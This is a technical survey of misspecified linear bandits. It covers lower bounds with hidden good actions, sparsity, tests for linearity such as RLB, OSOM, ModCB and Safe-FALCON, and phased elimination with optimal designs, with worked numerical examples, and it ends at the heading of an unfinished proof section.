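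The choice of x depends on the algorithm, so different algorithms may fail on different problems. The deviation ε is also large, at 1/4, because the best uniform fit predicts 1/2 for every article with features (0, 1). The theorem therefore does not show how much an algorithm must lose when all deviations are small.

The construction also needs about √T actions, which is 6,000 for 36 million rounds. Many news sites have more articles than that, but the theorem does not cover a small, fixed K as T grows. It cannot be extended to the case where K is at most d², because UCB is a counterexample. UCB's regret of √(KT) is then no larger than d√T, so ignoring logarithms it satisfies the theorem's condition, yet its regret is sublinear on every problem.

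For a larger but fixed K, the same argument gives a weaker bound. The algorithm may now show each ordinary article a number of times that grows like √T, which is enough to notice a click rate of 3/4. The change to x has to be smaller to go unnoticed. Suppose the ordinary articles are a gap g below the best one, and the change puts x a gap g above it. The algorithm shows x about d√T/(gK) times, and it needs about 1/g² showings to notice the change. It therefore misses the change if g is about K/(d√T), and the regret is then about

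gT = K√T/d.

With d = 10, K = 1,000 and T = 100 million, d√T is 100,000 and this bound, K√T/d, is about one million, or 0.01 per round. UCB's √(KT), which applies to any problem, is about 316,000. For fixed K, K√T/d is sublinear in T, so it does not rule out an algorithm with regret of order d√T on linear problems and sublinear regret on all others. Ghosh and colleagues pursue this goal by first testing for linearity, which works when almost every action deviates from it.

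### A good action hidden among K

A different argument gives a lower bound for small deviations. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for sequential decision problems. The paper's example is a binary tree of decisions in which only one final position has a reward. Lattimore and colleagues adapted the argument to bandits.

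Consider first a search without features. One of K actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and there is no noise. A learner has to identify the good action. Until it finds that action, it sees only zeros, so a learner that does not randomise tries the actions in a fixed order. If the good action is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + K) / K = (K + 1)/2.

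Randomising doesn't lower this average, because a randomised learner chooses at random among fixed orders, and none of them does better. So for any learner, the good action can be placed where finding it takes at least (K + 1)/2 tries in expectation. (The exact figure is 1/K lower, because a learner that has seen K − 1 zeros can infer where the reward is.) With 10,000 actions, that is about 5,000 tries.

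Features would normally shorten this search, but some features are no help even though a linear function of them approximates the rewards well. In high dimensions, a large number of vectors can be nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, and it is possible to choose K such vectors so that no inner product exceeds

γ = √( 8 log K / (d − 1) ).

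The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about representing many points in fewer dimensions, implies that, for a suitable γ, K unit vectors in fewer than K dimensions can have pairwise inner products of at most γ in absolute value. If these vectors are the features of the K actions, and one action, a\*, has reward δ while all the others have reward 0, then the weight vector θ = δa\* predicts exactly δ for a\* and at most δγ in absolute value for every other action. The misspecification level is therefore at most δγ.

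The same feature vectors work whichever action is a\*, so they give no clue to its identity. The learner has to search as if there were no features. For a given ε, the hidden reward can be as large as

δ = ε/γ = ε √( (d − 1) / (8 log K) ).

The factor √d arises because a linear function that peaks at one action has values about √d times smaller at the others. Deviations of size ε are therefore enough to cancel those values and hide a peak of about ε√d.

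The learner loses δ in every round until it finds a\*. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for some set of features, every algorithm has a problem with misspecification level at most ε on which

R(T) ≥ ε · min(T, (K − 1)/2) · √( (d − 1) / (8 log K) ).

If d = 1,001, K = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and T = 5,000, then γ is about 0.27 and the hidden reward δ is about 0.184, or 3.7 times ε. The formula gives regret of about 920.

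The proof gives a slightly smaller number here because the learner may run out of rounds before it finishes the search. If T is less than K, the average number of rounds before it finds a\* is T − T(T + 1)/(2K), which is 3,750 in this example. Regret is then about 690, or 0.14 per round. The order of the bound stays the same, and even an algorithm that is given ε and the whole construction cannot have lower average regret over the possible positions of a\*.

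The bound stops growing once T is larger than K. With a million rounds in the same example, it is about 920, or less than 0.001 per round, because a learner with that much time can try every action. Noise makes the search longer. With a noise standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a reward of 0.184 from zero takes on the order of 30 tries, so searching all 10,000 actions takes on the order of 300,000 rounds.

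The argument also shows how many actions a learner must try to get close to the best one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some features and a suitably large K, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

tries. The table gives this minimum for d = 1,001.

| How close the learner must get to the best reward | Minimum number of tries |
|---|---|
| 2ε | 19 trillion |
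| 3ε | 540,000 |
| 4ε | 1,200 |
| 6ε | 16 |
| 10ε | 2 |

A learner that must keep its error close to ε may therefore need a number of tries exponential in d, but the bound becomes trivial if the allowed error is a few times larger. Lattimore and colleagues also show that a learner can always get within order ε√d of the best action after at most 4d log log d + 16 tries if it uses an optimal design to choose which actions to try. For d = 1,001, that is about 7,750 tries, regardless of the number of actions.

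The upper and lower bounds match except for logarithmic factors, which can be large. In the example, ε√d is about 1.6, which is 8.6 times the hidden reward and exceeds the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites seven papers as showing that regret of order d√T + ε√d T is the best possible worst-case guarantee in various settings. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* gives a regret bound with a misspecification term of the same order for contexts that depend on earlier ones.

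### Why supervised learning avoids the factor √d

The hidden-action problem shows why the factor √d affects bandit learners but not the average error in supervised learning, such as ordinary regression.

Suppose a supervised learner predicts zero for all 10,000 actions in the example. Its only wrong prediction is for a\*, which is off by 0.184. If each action is equally likely to be tested, the average squared error is 0.184²/10,000, or about 0.0000034, far below ε² = 0.0025. The learner's average accuracy is almost perfect, even though its predictions contain no information about which action is a\*.

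A bandit learner with the same predictions loses 0.184 in nearly every round. Regret compares the learner with the best action, a\*, so its prediction for a\* matters more than its predictions for the other 9,999 actions. Even a learner that samples actions uniformly and fits their rewards well on average may have no data on a\*.

Du and colleagues describe this as a distribution mismatch. Supervised learning works well if training data comes from the distribution on which predictions need to be accurate. A bandit learner needs accurate predictions for good actions, but it does not know which actions those are. If it could watch an expert who always took the best action, it could solve the hidden-action problem with a single observation.

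In the sequential version, Du and colleagues show that the learner can need exponentially many attempts even if it knows exactly where every decision leads and can start from any position, leaving only the rewards unknown. The difficulty therefore also doesn't come from reaching the right situation to test. Zanette and colleagues use a scaled-down version of the bandit problem as one step of a longer problem, so the learner can incur the loss at every step.

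### Do real features hide good actions?

Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, because random features almost always produce it. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, accept the lower bound but point out that someone could generate the features without knowing anything about the rewards, so it is unsurprising that they don't help the learner find a high reward. The approximation error is low because there are so many features.

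Van Roy and Dong set the hidden reward to 1. The construction then requires

ε√d ≥ √(8 log K).

For K = 10,000, the right-hand side is about 8.6. With 819 random features, a linear model can approximate any such reward function to within 0.3, whichever action has the reward, so an error of 0.3 with 819 features is not evidence that the features are informative. Random features cannot guarantee the same error with only five features.

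They also prove that learning is efficient when ε√d is small. Their algorithm, for rewards without noise, keeps every weight vector of length at most 1 that fits the observations about as well as deviations of size ε allow. It then tries the action on which the remaining weight vectors disagree most. An observation can rule out many weight vectors if they disagree strongly, and in d dimensions this can happen only a limited number of times. The algorithm finds an action within

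2ε ( 1 + √( 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) ) )

of the best after at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) tries, however many actions there are. With d = 6 and ε = 0.004, it needs at most 166 tries to get within about 0.11 of the best reward. That would be useful for rewards spread between 0 and 1, but it is far too coarse for click rates of a few percent.

Neither result covers intermediate values of ε√d. Van Roy and Dong guarantee an action within 1/4 of the best under the simple condition that ε√d is at most 0.01, although they expect their algorithm to work for some larger values too. The lower bound applies only when ε√d is above √(8 log K), which rises with the number of actions, K.

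The reply is persuasive about what the example means, but it does not help a learner avoid the bound. Real features are probably more informative than random vectors, since people usually choose features they expect to predict rewards, but this is an additional assumption. If the only guarantee is that the rewards are within ε of some linear function, and the features happen to be nearly orthogonal, a learner can't rule out a hidden good action.

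The unavoidable error depends on the geometry of the features. Lattimore and colleagues measure this dependence by asking how well a learner could estimate all the rewards after trying only q actions. Some weight vectors may give small predictions on those q actions and much larger predictions elsewhere. For each choice of q actions, consider the largest possible ratio, over all weight vectors, of the biggest prediction on any action to the biggest prediction on the chosen ones. λ_q is the smallest this largest ratio can be when the q actions are chosen well. With q tries, no learner can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ_q) on every action, but an error of ε(1 + 2λ_q) is achievable.

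If each action has a single feature between −1 and 1, and one action has the feature 1, trying that action alone makes λ₁ equal to 1. The learner can then estimate every reward to within 3ε. In the hidden-action example, λ_q is at least 1/γ, or 3.7, even if the learner tries all but one of the 10,000 actions, because the weight vector that points towards the untried action predicts 1 there and at most 0.27 everywhere else. This measure concerns estimating all the rewards, and Lattimore and colleagues did not find a corresponding lower bound for the easier task of finding one good action.

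Features can stop helping altogether when the linear model's error is large enough. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies learners that only have to identify good actions, regardless of the reward they collect along the way. If the allowed deviation from linearity exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as for a learner with no features. The threshold is at most the difference between the highest and lowest expected rewards. A learner that knows its model is wrong but has no upper bound on the error is effectively in the same position as one with no features.

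### When only a few features matter

In the hidden-action problem, θ is a multiple of the feature vector of a\*, so all d features can affect the reward. Requiring θ to be sparse, so that only a few features matter, rules out most such problems, but every action's reward can still deviate from the linear model by up to ε. Lattimore and colleagues were only modestly optimistic that sparsity would help, because it helps little even when rewards are exactly linear.

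Dong and Yang (2023) showed in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that if only s of the d features have non-zero weights, a learner can find an action whose expected reward is within a constant multiple of ε of the best after about (d/ε)ˢ tries. For a fixed s, this is polynomial in d, whereas without sparsity the number of tries can be exponential in d.

Their algorithm starts with a long list of candidate weight vectors and eliminates those that make bad predictions. A slightly simplified version, for noiseless rewards and for feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, works as follows.

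1. For every set of s features, place a grid of weight vectors on those features, fine enough that every possible weight vector is within ε/2 of a grid point. The points on all these grids are the candidates.
2. Look for two candidates whose predictions for some action differ by more than 3ε.
3. Try that action. Its reward cannot be within 1.5ε of both predictions, so at least one candidate is off by more than 1.5ε. Eliminate every such candidate of the two.
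4. Repeat until no two remaining candidates differ by more than 3ε on any action. Then pick any remaining candidate and take the action with its highest prediction.

The candidate closest to the true θ always survives. Its grid error changes a prediction by at most ε/2, and the deviation adds at most ε, so its predictions are off by at most 1.5ε. At the end, every surviving candidate's predictions are within 3ε of this one's on every action, and therefore within 4.5ε of every reward. The chosen action is thus at most 9ε worse than the best. Dong and Yang also round the features and get slightly different constants.

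Each try eliminates at least one candidate, so the number of candidates limits the number of tries. With d = 100, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, there are 4,950 pairs of features and at most 1,681 grid points per pair, or about 8.3 million candidates. If all 100 features could matter, a similar grid could need about 10¹⁶¹ points. Trying every article on most news sites would take fewer than 8.3 million tries, so the result is mainly useful when the number of actions is enormous.

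Dong and Yang can remove the factor (1/ε)ˢ by accepting an error of order ε√s instead of ε. For each set of s features, the learner estimates the weights by least squares from a few well-chosen actions, which leaves one candidate per set instead of a grid. The learner then eliminates candidates in the same way. The number of tries is of order s log s times the number of sets. The error ε√s is still much smaller than ε√d when few features matter.

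They also prove a lower bound with a sparse version of the hidden-action problem. The feature vectors are again nearly orthogonal, but each has at most about s non-zero entries, so θ = δa\* is sparse too. Finding an action within D of the best then takes at least on the order of exp(c·s·ε/D) tries for some constant c, provided s/d is small enough compared with ε/D. When D is proportional to ε, this bound is exponential in s.

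Dong and Yang call their upper bound nearly tight, but this applies only to its exponential dependence on s. Their lower bound contains neither dˢ nor (1/ε)ˢ, and they acknowledge that the (1/ε)ˢ factor might be improved. With s = 2, the lower bound is only a constant, compared with millions of tries for the algorithm.

Finding a good action is also easier than estimating every reward accurately. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) shows that even with one feature, estimating all rewards to within less than 2ε with probability 0.95 takes at least 0.9K tries. Suppose every action has the same feature, so a linear model predicts the same reward for all of them. If the learner has seen only zero rewards, the common prediction could be anywhere between −ε and ε, and an untried action could have any reward between −2ε and 2ε. Any estimate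 for that action is therefore at least 2ε from one of these extremes.

This doubling matters when a learner makes H decisions in sequence. If it estimates the last step first and uses the result to estimate the step before, the error can double at each step, growing exponentially in H. Du, Yang and Wang avoid this growth by eliminating candidates separately at each step, using data from complete sequences of decisions. For a fixed number of relevant features, their algorithm finds a strategy within order Hε of the best after a polynomial number of samples. They also prove that no algorithm with a polynomial number of samples can improve on this error by more than logarithmic factors.

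## Can the learner test whether the rewards are linear?

With many actions, LinUCB has lower regret than UCB if the rewards are linear, but its regret can grow linearly with time if they are not. A learner could avoid this risk by testing for linearity and then choosing between the two algorithms. Such a test works if most actions deviate clearly from the linear model. It will probably miss a single deviating action, and it needs very many samples to detect small deviations, which can still cause linear regret.

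### The Robust Linear Bandit algorithm

Ghosh and colleagues proposed Robust Linear Bandit (RLB) for problems with a fixed set of actions. It runs one test at the start and then commits to LinUCB or UCB.

1. Pick d + 1 actions, the first d of which have linearly independent features, and take each of them n times.
2. Fit a weight vector to the rewards of the first d actions by regularised least squares, with the same confidence ellipsoid as in LinUCB.
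3. Use the ellipsoid to compute an interval for the expected reward of the last action.
4. Compute a second interval for the same quantity from the average of that action's own n rewards.
5. Widen both intervals by a factor of √(log n).
6. If the intervals overlap, use LinUCB for all remaining rounds. Otherwise, use UCB.

A linear model with d weights can exactly fit the expected rewards of d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent, even if the rewards of other actions don't fit the model. The test therefore needs one more action, d + 1 in total, to detect a misfit.

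The intervals are conservative. In the earlier example, two actions have features 1 and 2 and rewards −1 and −0.5, and LinUCB has linear regret. With the same settings as before and n = 100, RLB fits action 1 and predicts a reward of −1.98 for action 2, with a margin of 2.0 after widening. The true reward of −0.5 lies inside this interval, so RLB chooses LinUCB. The intervals separate only after several hundred samples of each action.

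### Which deviations the test can find

Ghosh and colleagues state their guarantee for non-sparse deviations, which have a precise definition. Draw d + 1 actions at random, a₁ to a_{d+1}, with the first d linearly independent. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the first d feature vectors, and let m be the vector of their expected rewards. The weights A⁻¹m then fit these d actions exactly. The rewards have the (l, β) deviation property if

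P( |⟨a_{d+1}, A⁻¹m⟩ − μ(a_{d+1})| ≥ l ) ≥ 1 − β.

Here l is the minimum prediction error, and β is an upper bound on the probability that a draw of actions gives a smaller error. This probability is taken only over the draw of actions. This β is unrelated to the multiplier in LinUCB's bonus. Ghosh and colleagues allow the learner to pick the d + 1 actions arbitrarily, but unless β is zero, the learner should draw them at random for the guarantee to apply.

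Suppose one of 1,000 actions deviates and d = 20. A draw of 21 actions includes it with probability 2.1%, so β is at least 0.979. In the other 97.9% of draws, the rewards of the drawn actions are exactly linear, and RLB will almost certainly choose LinUCB however many samples it takes. If 100 actions deviate, a draw misses all of them about 11% of the time. If 200 deviate, it misses all of them about 0.9% of the time.

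### How often the test may be wrong

RLB can raise a false alarm, choosing UCB when the rewards are linear, or miss a deviation, choosing LinUCB when they are not. Let δ₁ bound the probability of a false alarm. The probability of a miss is at most δ₂ + β, where δ₂ allows for noise and β for an unlucky draw of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bounds of Ghosh and colleagues are

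- n(d + 1) + d√T + δ₁√(KT) if the rewards are linear;
- n(d + 1) + √(KT) + (δ₂ + β)T if they have the (l, β) deviation property.

A false alarm does little harm, because UCB also works on linear rewards. The last term of the first bound is at most d√T if δ₁ is at most d/√K, which is 0.63 for d = 20 and K = 1,000.

A miss can add a fixed amount of regret in every remaining round. Ghosh and colleagues summarise RLB's regret under large non-sparse deviations as √(KT), but this follows from their bound only if δ₂ + β is at most about √(K/T). With K = 1,000 and T = 100 million, that limit is about 0.003, but β alone is about 0.009 if 200 actions deviate. If LinUCB loses 0.5 per round after a miss, misses then add about 450,000 to the average regret, while √(KT) is only about 316,000.

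More samples per action reduce δ₂, for which the paper gives the formula

δ₂ = exp( −n(l − w)² / (2R²) ),

where R is the noise level and w, the sum of the two widened margins, must be smaller than l. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a sampling phase of log T rounds in total, which is too short in most cases. Each action then gets only log T/(d + 1) samples, so δ₂ is at best T to the power −l²/(2R²(d + 1)). For δ₂T to be at most √T, l has to be at least R√(d + 1), or 4.6 times the noise level when d = 20. Taking each action a suitable multiple of (R²/l²) log T times fixes this for large T, but the learner then has to know how small l might be.

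Increasing n does not change β, so for a fixed problem with β above zero, the bound is linear in T. Repeating the whole test with fresh random draws would help. If the learner chooses UCB as soon as any test finds a deviation, the probability that all r tests miss it is at most (δ₂ + β)ʳ, so r only has to grow like log T. With β = 0.009 and a negligible δ₂, two tests reduce the probability of a miss to about 0.00008. If only one action among 1,000 deviates, the learner needs about 270 tests to reduce that probability to 0.003, and by then it has tried nearly every action.

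Lattimore and colleagues describe RLB's regret as min(d, √K)√T, up to logarithms, when testing linearity adds little regret. They are mainly interested in problems where K is about as large as T. Switching to UCB does not help in those problems, because its regret of roughly √(KT) is then about T.

### Deviations too small to detect

A deviation from linearity can be too small for RLB to detect and still large enough to make LinUCB fail. Suppose the rewards in the two-action example are −0.02 and −0.01, with a noise standard deviation of 1. A fit to action 1 predicts −0.04 for action 2, which is off by 0.03. With the same settings as before, RLB's intervals separate only after at least about three million samples of each action. But if we ignore noise in its estimates, LinUCB switches to the worse action after about 340,000 rounds and then loses 0.01 per round. Over 100 million rounds, its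 regret is about one million, compared with about 14,000 for √(KT).

Detecting a prediction error of l generally takes on the order of (d + 1)R²/l² rounds, ignoring logarithms, so halving l makes the test four times as long. Some undetected deviations are harmless. Ghosh and colleagues note that they could widen their definition of "linear" to include deviations small enough to meet the condition of Gopalan and colleagues, under which LinUCB keeps its usual regret. But RLB offers no protection against deviations that are too large to meet this condition and too small for RLB to detect.

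### The experiments

Ghosh and colleagues first tested RLB on simulated problems with 1,000 actions, d = 20, n = 50 and a noise level of 0.1. The test takes 1,050 rounds. They report an error rate of 0.0001 both for linear rewards and for rewards where every action deviates by more than 2. These deviations are easy to detect because they are more than 20 times the noise level of a single observation. The experiment also had only 1,000 runs, too few to measure an error rate of 0.0001. Even if no errors occurred, the true rate could be as high as 0.003.

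The Yahoo ranking data, with 500 clusters as actions and d = 50, is a harder case. With n = 70, RLB correctly chooses UCB, but the test takes 3,570 rounds and incurs high regret. In that time, UCB could have tried every cluster seven times. With n = 10, the test takes only 510 rounds, but the intervals are so wide that RLB wrongly chooses LinUCB. With 800 clusters, n = 50 is enough for RLB to choose correctly, but n = 10 is again too small.

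This shows that RLB can detect nonlinearity in real data if n is large enough, but not that the test is worth running. UCB has the smaller worst-case bound here even when rewards are linear, so a learner could have chosen UCB without testing.

### Testing during learning

Later algorithms keep testing as they learn, and some of them compare rewards instead of predictions. Most address a different choice between models, in problems with few actions and changing contexts. The simpler model gives each action a fixed expected reward, and the linear model adds an effect of the context. *Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy, 2021) points out that with a large, fixed set of actions, the linear model is instead the simpler one. These tests check whether the features matter, and their guarantees assume that the linear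 model is correct if they do.

The OSOM algorithm (Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett, 2019) starts with UCB, which ignores the features. In every round, it also computes which action an optimistic linear model would take and what reward that model would predict. It adds up these predictions and subtracts the rewards UCB has collected. If the difference after t rounds exceeds a threshold of order (√d + √K)√t, OSOM switches permanently to the linear model.

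The threshold roughly equals the regret that a good linear algorithm would have over the same period. So if the features matter too little to trigger the switch, ignoring them leads to no more regret than using them would. RLB lacks this protection against small undetected effects because its decision does not depend on how much reward is at stake.

OSOM requires strong assumptions about the contexts. Each action's features must be drawn at random again in every round, with mean zero and enough variation in every direction, so a fixed set of actions does not qualify. Under these assumptions, UCB's choices provide data on all the weights, and OSOM needs no extra exploration.

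*Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) requires sufficient variation in the features only on average over the actions. Its algorithm, ModCB, chooses among linear models with more and more features. It estimates how much a larger model would reduce the squared prediction error, without estimating all the weights. To choose between fixed rewards and a linear model, ModCB estimates θᵀΣθ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over feature vectors x from uniformly random actions. If y is the reward minus the action's average reward, then xy has mean Σθ. For two independent observations, the product (x₁y₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x₂y₂) therefore has mean θᵀΣθ, and ModCB averages this product over many pairs. About √d observations are enough to detect an improvement, compared with about d to learn the weights.

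ModCB could detect a deviation from a small linear model if extra features, such as products of visitor and article features, account for it. But one of the candidate models has to be exactly right. To collect suitable data, ModCB also takes random actions, with a probability that falls like t^(−1/3), where t is the round number. This adds up to about 15,000 random actions over a million rounds.

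Muthukumar and Krishnamurthy developed two variants of ModCB. ModCB.U effectively ignores directions in which the features hardly vary, so it only requires the contexts to be drawn independently from one distribution. ModCB.A uses the current features to check whether UCB's choice would keep the collected data varied enough. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it explores at random as often as ModCB does.

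| Algorithm | Required variation in the features | Regret if the features matter | Value for d = 100 and T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSOM | For every action | √(dT) | 10,000 |
| ModCB | On average over actions | d^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 |
| ModCB.U | None | d^(1/6) T^(5/6) | 215,000 |
| ModCB.A | For every action | √(dT) | 10,000 |
| ModCB.A | On average over actions | d^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 46,000 |

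The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on K. The values are much larger under weaker assumptions, and the one for ModCB.U corresponds to a loss of about 0.2 per round. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives a related test that estimates the best reward achievable under each model, with a better dependence on the number of actions.

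Random contexts make these guarantees possible. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, cite a result that, in bandits without contexts, an algorithm with regret of order √T against one particular action must have regret of order K√T against some other action in the worst case. This rules out similar guarantees for choosing between smaller and larger sets of actions.

### Testing for lost reward

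Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, allow every candidate model to be wrong. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, tests whether rewards have fallen below what it should earn if the model were right, but does not test for nonlinearity directly.

Safe-FALCON works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. In each stage, it fits a model to the data from the previous stage, then chooses actions at random, favouring those with high predicted rewards more strongly in later stages. It computes a cautious estimate of the average reward in each completed stage. If its total reward falls too far below what the best of these estimates implies, it returns permanently to the way it chose actions in the stage with that estimate.

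In one example, the context x is uniform between 0 and 1. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and action 2 always gives 0.5. A linear model can pick the right action in every context, but FALCON+, which is Safe-FALCON without the test, alternates between good and bad stages. In a good stage, it takes action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, so it collects little data on the contexts where action 1 gives 0. The next model is therefore poor, but its mistakes provide the missing data, and the cycle repeats. In 50 simulations, Safe-FALCON detected the problem sometime after its twelfth stage, which began at about round 4,000, and its average regret did not rise in later stages.

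The extra regret is of order ε√K T, where ε is here an average misspecification level that the learner does not need to know. This is still linear in T, but small deviations can cause only small losses, even if the test never detects them. However, Safe-FALCON stops learning once it returns to an earlier stage.

Unstable behaviour like that of FALCON+ also makes it harder to test for linearity using logged data. Guo and Xu (2025) show in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that when the model is wrong, LinUCB's choices in a given context may never converge, which can make standard confidence intervals invalid. They recommend algorithms that choose actions at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the estimates and eventually converge. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its recorded probability then gives valid confidence intervals for the best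 linear approximation, even if the rewards are not linear.

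## How does elimination with an optimal design limit the damage?

Phased elimination limits a learner's losses on a fixed set of actions without testing for linearity or knowing ε. The learner uses only the features to decide which actions to sample, drops those that look clearly worse, and repeats with the rest. If the rewards are not linear, it can drop the best action, but an action almost as good then survives. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the method's regret is at most of order √(dT log(KT)) + εT√d log T. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the worst-case lower bound when K is about as large as T.

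### Choosing which actions to sample

An optimal design depends only on the features, so it avoids LinUCB's feedback loop between biased estimates and the data it collects. A design ρ gives each action a a share ρ(a) of the samples, and the shares add up to 1. Let

G(ρ) = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ and g(ρ) = max over a of aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a.

If the learner takes n samples in these proportions, the noise in its least-squares prediction for action a has variance aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a/n, in units of the variance of a single observation. The largest such variance over all actions is g(ρ)/n, so a good design has a small g(ρ).

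Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the feature vectors span all d dimensions, the following statements are equivalent:

- ρ minimises g(ρ);
- ρ maximises log det G(ρ);
- g(ρ) = d.

Some optimal design also uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different actions.

Two short calculations prove most of the theorem. First, the average of aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a, weighted by ρ, is the trace of G(ρ)⁻¹G(ρ), which is d for every design, so the maximum is at least d. Second, moving a little weight to action a changes log det G(ρ) at the rate aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a − d. If ρ maximizes log det G(ρ), no such move can increase it, so aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a is at most d for every action.

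The points x with xᵀG(ρ)⁻¹x ≤ d form an ellipsoid centred at the origin. For an optimal design, it is the smallest such ellipsoid, by volume, that contains every feature vector. The sampled actions all lie on its surface, because the average of xᵀG(ρ)⁻¹x over them, weighted by ρ, equals its maximum, d. The learner therefore samples the most extreme actions and never has to extrapolate far. With one feature, it samples only the action whose feature is largest in absolute value.

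A near-optimal design can use far fewer actions than an optimal one. Lattimore and colleagues use a result from Michael Todd's book on minimum-volume ellipsoids, which gives a design with g(ρ) ≤ 2d and at most 4d log log d + 16 actions. For d = 100, this bound is about 630 actions, compared with 5,050 for an optimal design.

### How far off the predictions can be

Suppose first that there is no noise. The learner tries each action in the near-optimal design once and computes the weighted least-squares estimate

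θ̂ = G(ρ)⁻¹ Σ ρ(a)μ(a)a.

Since μ(a) = ⟨a, θ⟩ + Δ(a), the error in the linear part of the prediction for any action b is

⟨b, θ̂ − θ⟩ = Σ ρ(a)Δ(a) bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a.

No deviation exceeds ε, so this is at most ε Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a| in absolute value. The average of a set of numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares, which gives

ε Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a| ≤ ε √( Σ ρ(a)(bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a)² ) = ε √( bᵀG(ρ)⁻¹b ) ≤ ε√(2d).

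The equality holds because Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ is G(ρ), which cancels one of the two inverses. Action b may itself deviate from the linear model by ε, so the prediction differs from its true expected reward by at most

ε + ε√(2d).

If the learner then picks the action with the highest prediction, its choice is at most twice this amount worse than the best action.

The factor √d can appear in the actual error, not only in the proof. Suppose the actions are the d unit vectors, each with one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, plus one action whose features are all 1/√d. Sampling the unit vectors equally often is an optimal design. If each of their rewards is ε above its linear value, every estimated weight is too high by ε, and the prediction for the last action is too high by d · ε/√d = ε√d.

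### An example with three actions

Three actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) and expected rewards 0.6, 0.5 and 0.44. The best uniform fit is θ = (0.5, 0.4), which is off by 0.1 for every action, so ε = 0.1. The optimal design splits the samples equally between the first two actions. G(ρ) is then half the identity matrix, so aᵀG(ρ)⁻¹a is 2 for the first two actions and 1.44 for the third. The ellipsoid is the unit circle, and the third action lies inside it.

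Least squares fits the first two rewards exactly, with θ̂ = (0.6, 0.5), and predicts 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.66 for the third action, but its true reward is 0.44. A learner that commits to the highest prediction after this one round of sampling drops the best action and loses 0.16 per round. The prediction is off by 0.22, or 2.2ε, which is the largest error possible for this action under this design. The estimated weights contribute 1.2ε of it, and the action's own deviation contributes ε.

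Sampling in phases gives the learner a chance to correct such a mistake, because the learner computes a new design whenever it drops an action. Here, the second action has the lowest prediction, so the learner drops it first. The learner then has to sample the third action directly and finds that its reward is 0.44.

### Phased elimination step by step

Lattimore and colleagues analyse a version of phased elimination that takes as input the features and a number α, which controls how often its confidence intervals may fail. They set α = 1/(KT), so the learner has to know T. They assume the noise is R-sub-Gaussian with R = 1.

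1. **Start.** Set m = ⌈4d log log d⌉ + 16, and make all K actions active.
2. **Design.** Find a design ρ on the active actions with g(ρ) ≤ 2d that uses at most 4d log log d + 16 of them.
3. **Plan.** Set u(a) = ⌈mρ(a)⌉ for each active action. Rounding up adds at most one sample per action in the design, so the phase lasts at most 2m rounds.
4. **Sample.** Take each active action exactly u(a) times.
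5. **Estimate.** Compute θ̂ by ordinary least squares from the data of this phase only.
6. **Eliminate.** Drop every action whose predicted reward is more than 2√((4d/m) log(1/α)) below the highest prediction.
7. **Repeat.** Double m and return to step 2. (The paper prints a return to step 1, which would reset m and bring back all the actions.)

If the remaining actions no longer span d dimensions, the algorithm works in the smaller space that they do span.

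Step 5 ignores earlier data, but the latest phase contains about half of all the data so far because each phase is twice as long as the one before. Using only the latest phase also allows ordinary confidence intervals, because the choice of actions within a phase does not depend on that phase's noise. These intervals are narrower than LinUCB's, which is why the first term of the regret bound is √(dT log(KT)) instead of d√T. For very large or infinite action sets, where log K would exceed d, a different argument gives d√(T log T).

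The table shows the decisive phases for the three-action example with T = 1,000,000, ignoring noise in the estimates. The last column changes the first two rewards to 0.56 and 0.54, which leaves ε at 0.1 and the first prediction for action 3 at 0.66.

| Rounds in the phase | Elimination threshold | Rewards 0.60, 0.50, 0.44 | Rewards 0.56, 0.54, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,336 | 0.182 | All actions stay | All actions stay |
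| 28,672 | 0.129 | Action 2 goes | All actions stay |
| 57,344 | 0.091 | Action 3 goes | Actions 1 and 2 go |

With the original rewards, the algorithm finds the best action, and its total regret is about 7,500. With the changed rewards, actions 1 and 2 are 0.10 and 0.12 below the misleading prediction for action 3. Both gaps lie between two consecutive thresholds, so the algorithm drops both actions in the same phase, before ever trying action 3. It loses 0.12 in each of the remaining 885,000 rounds, for a total regret of about 107,000.

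### Proof of the regret bound

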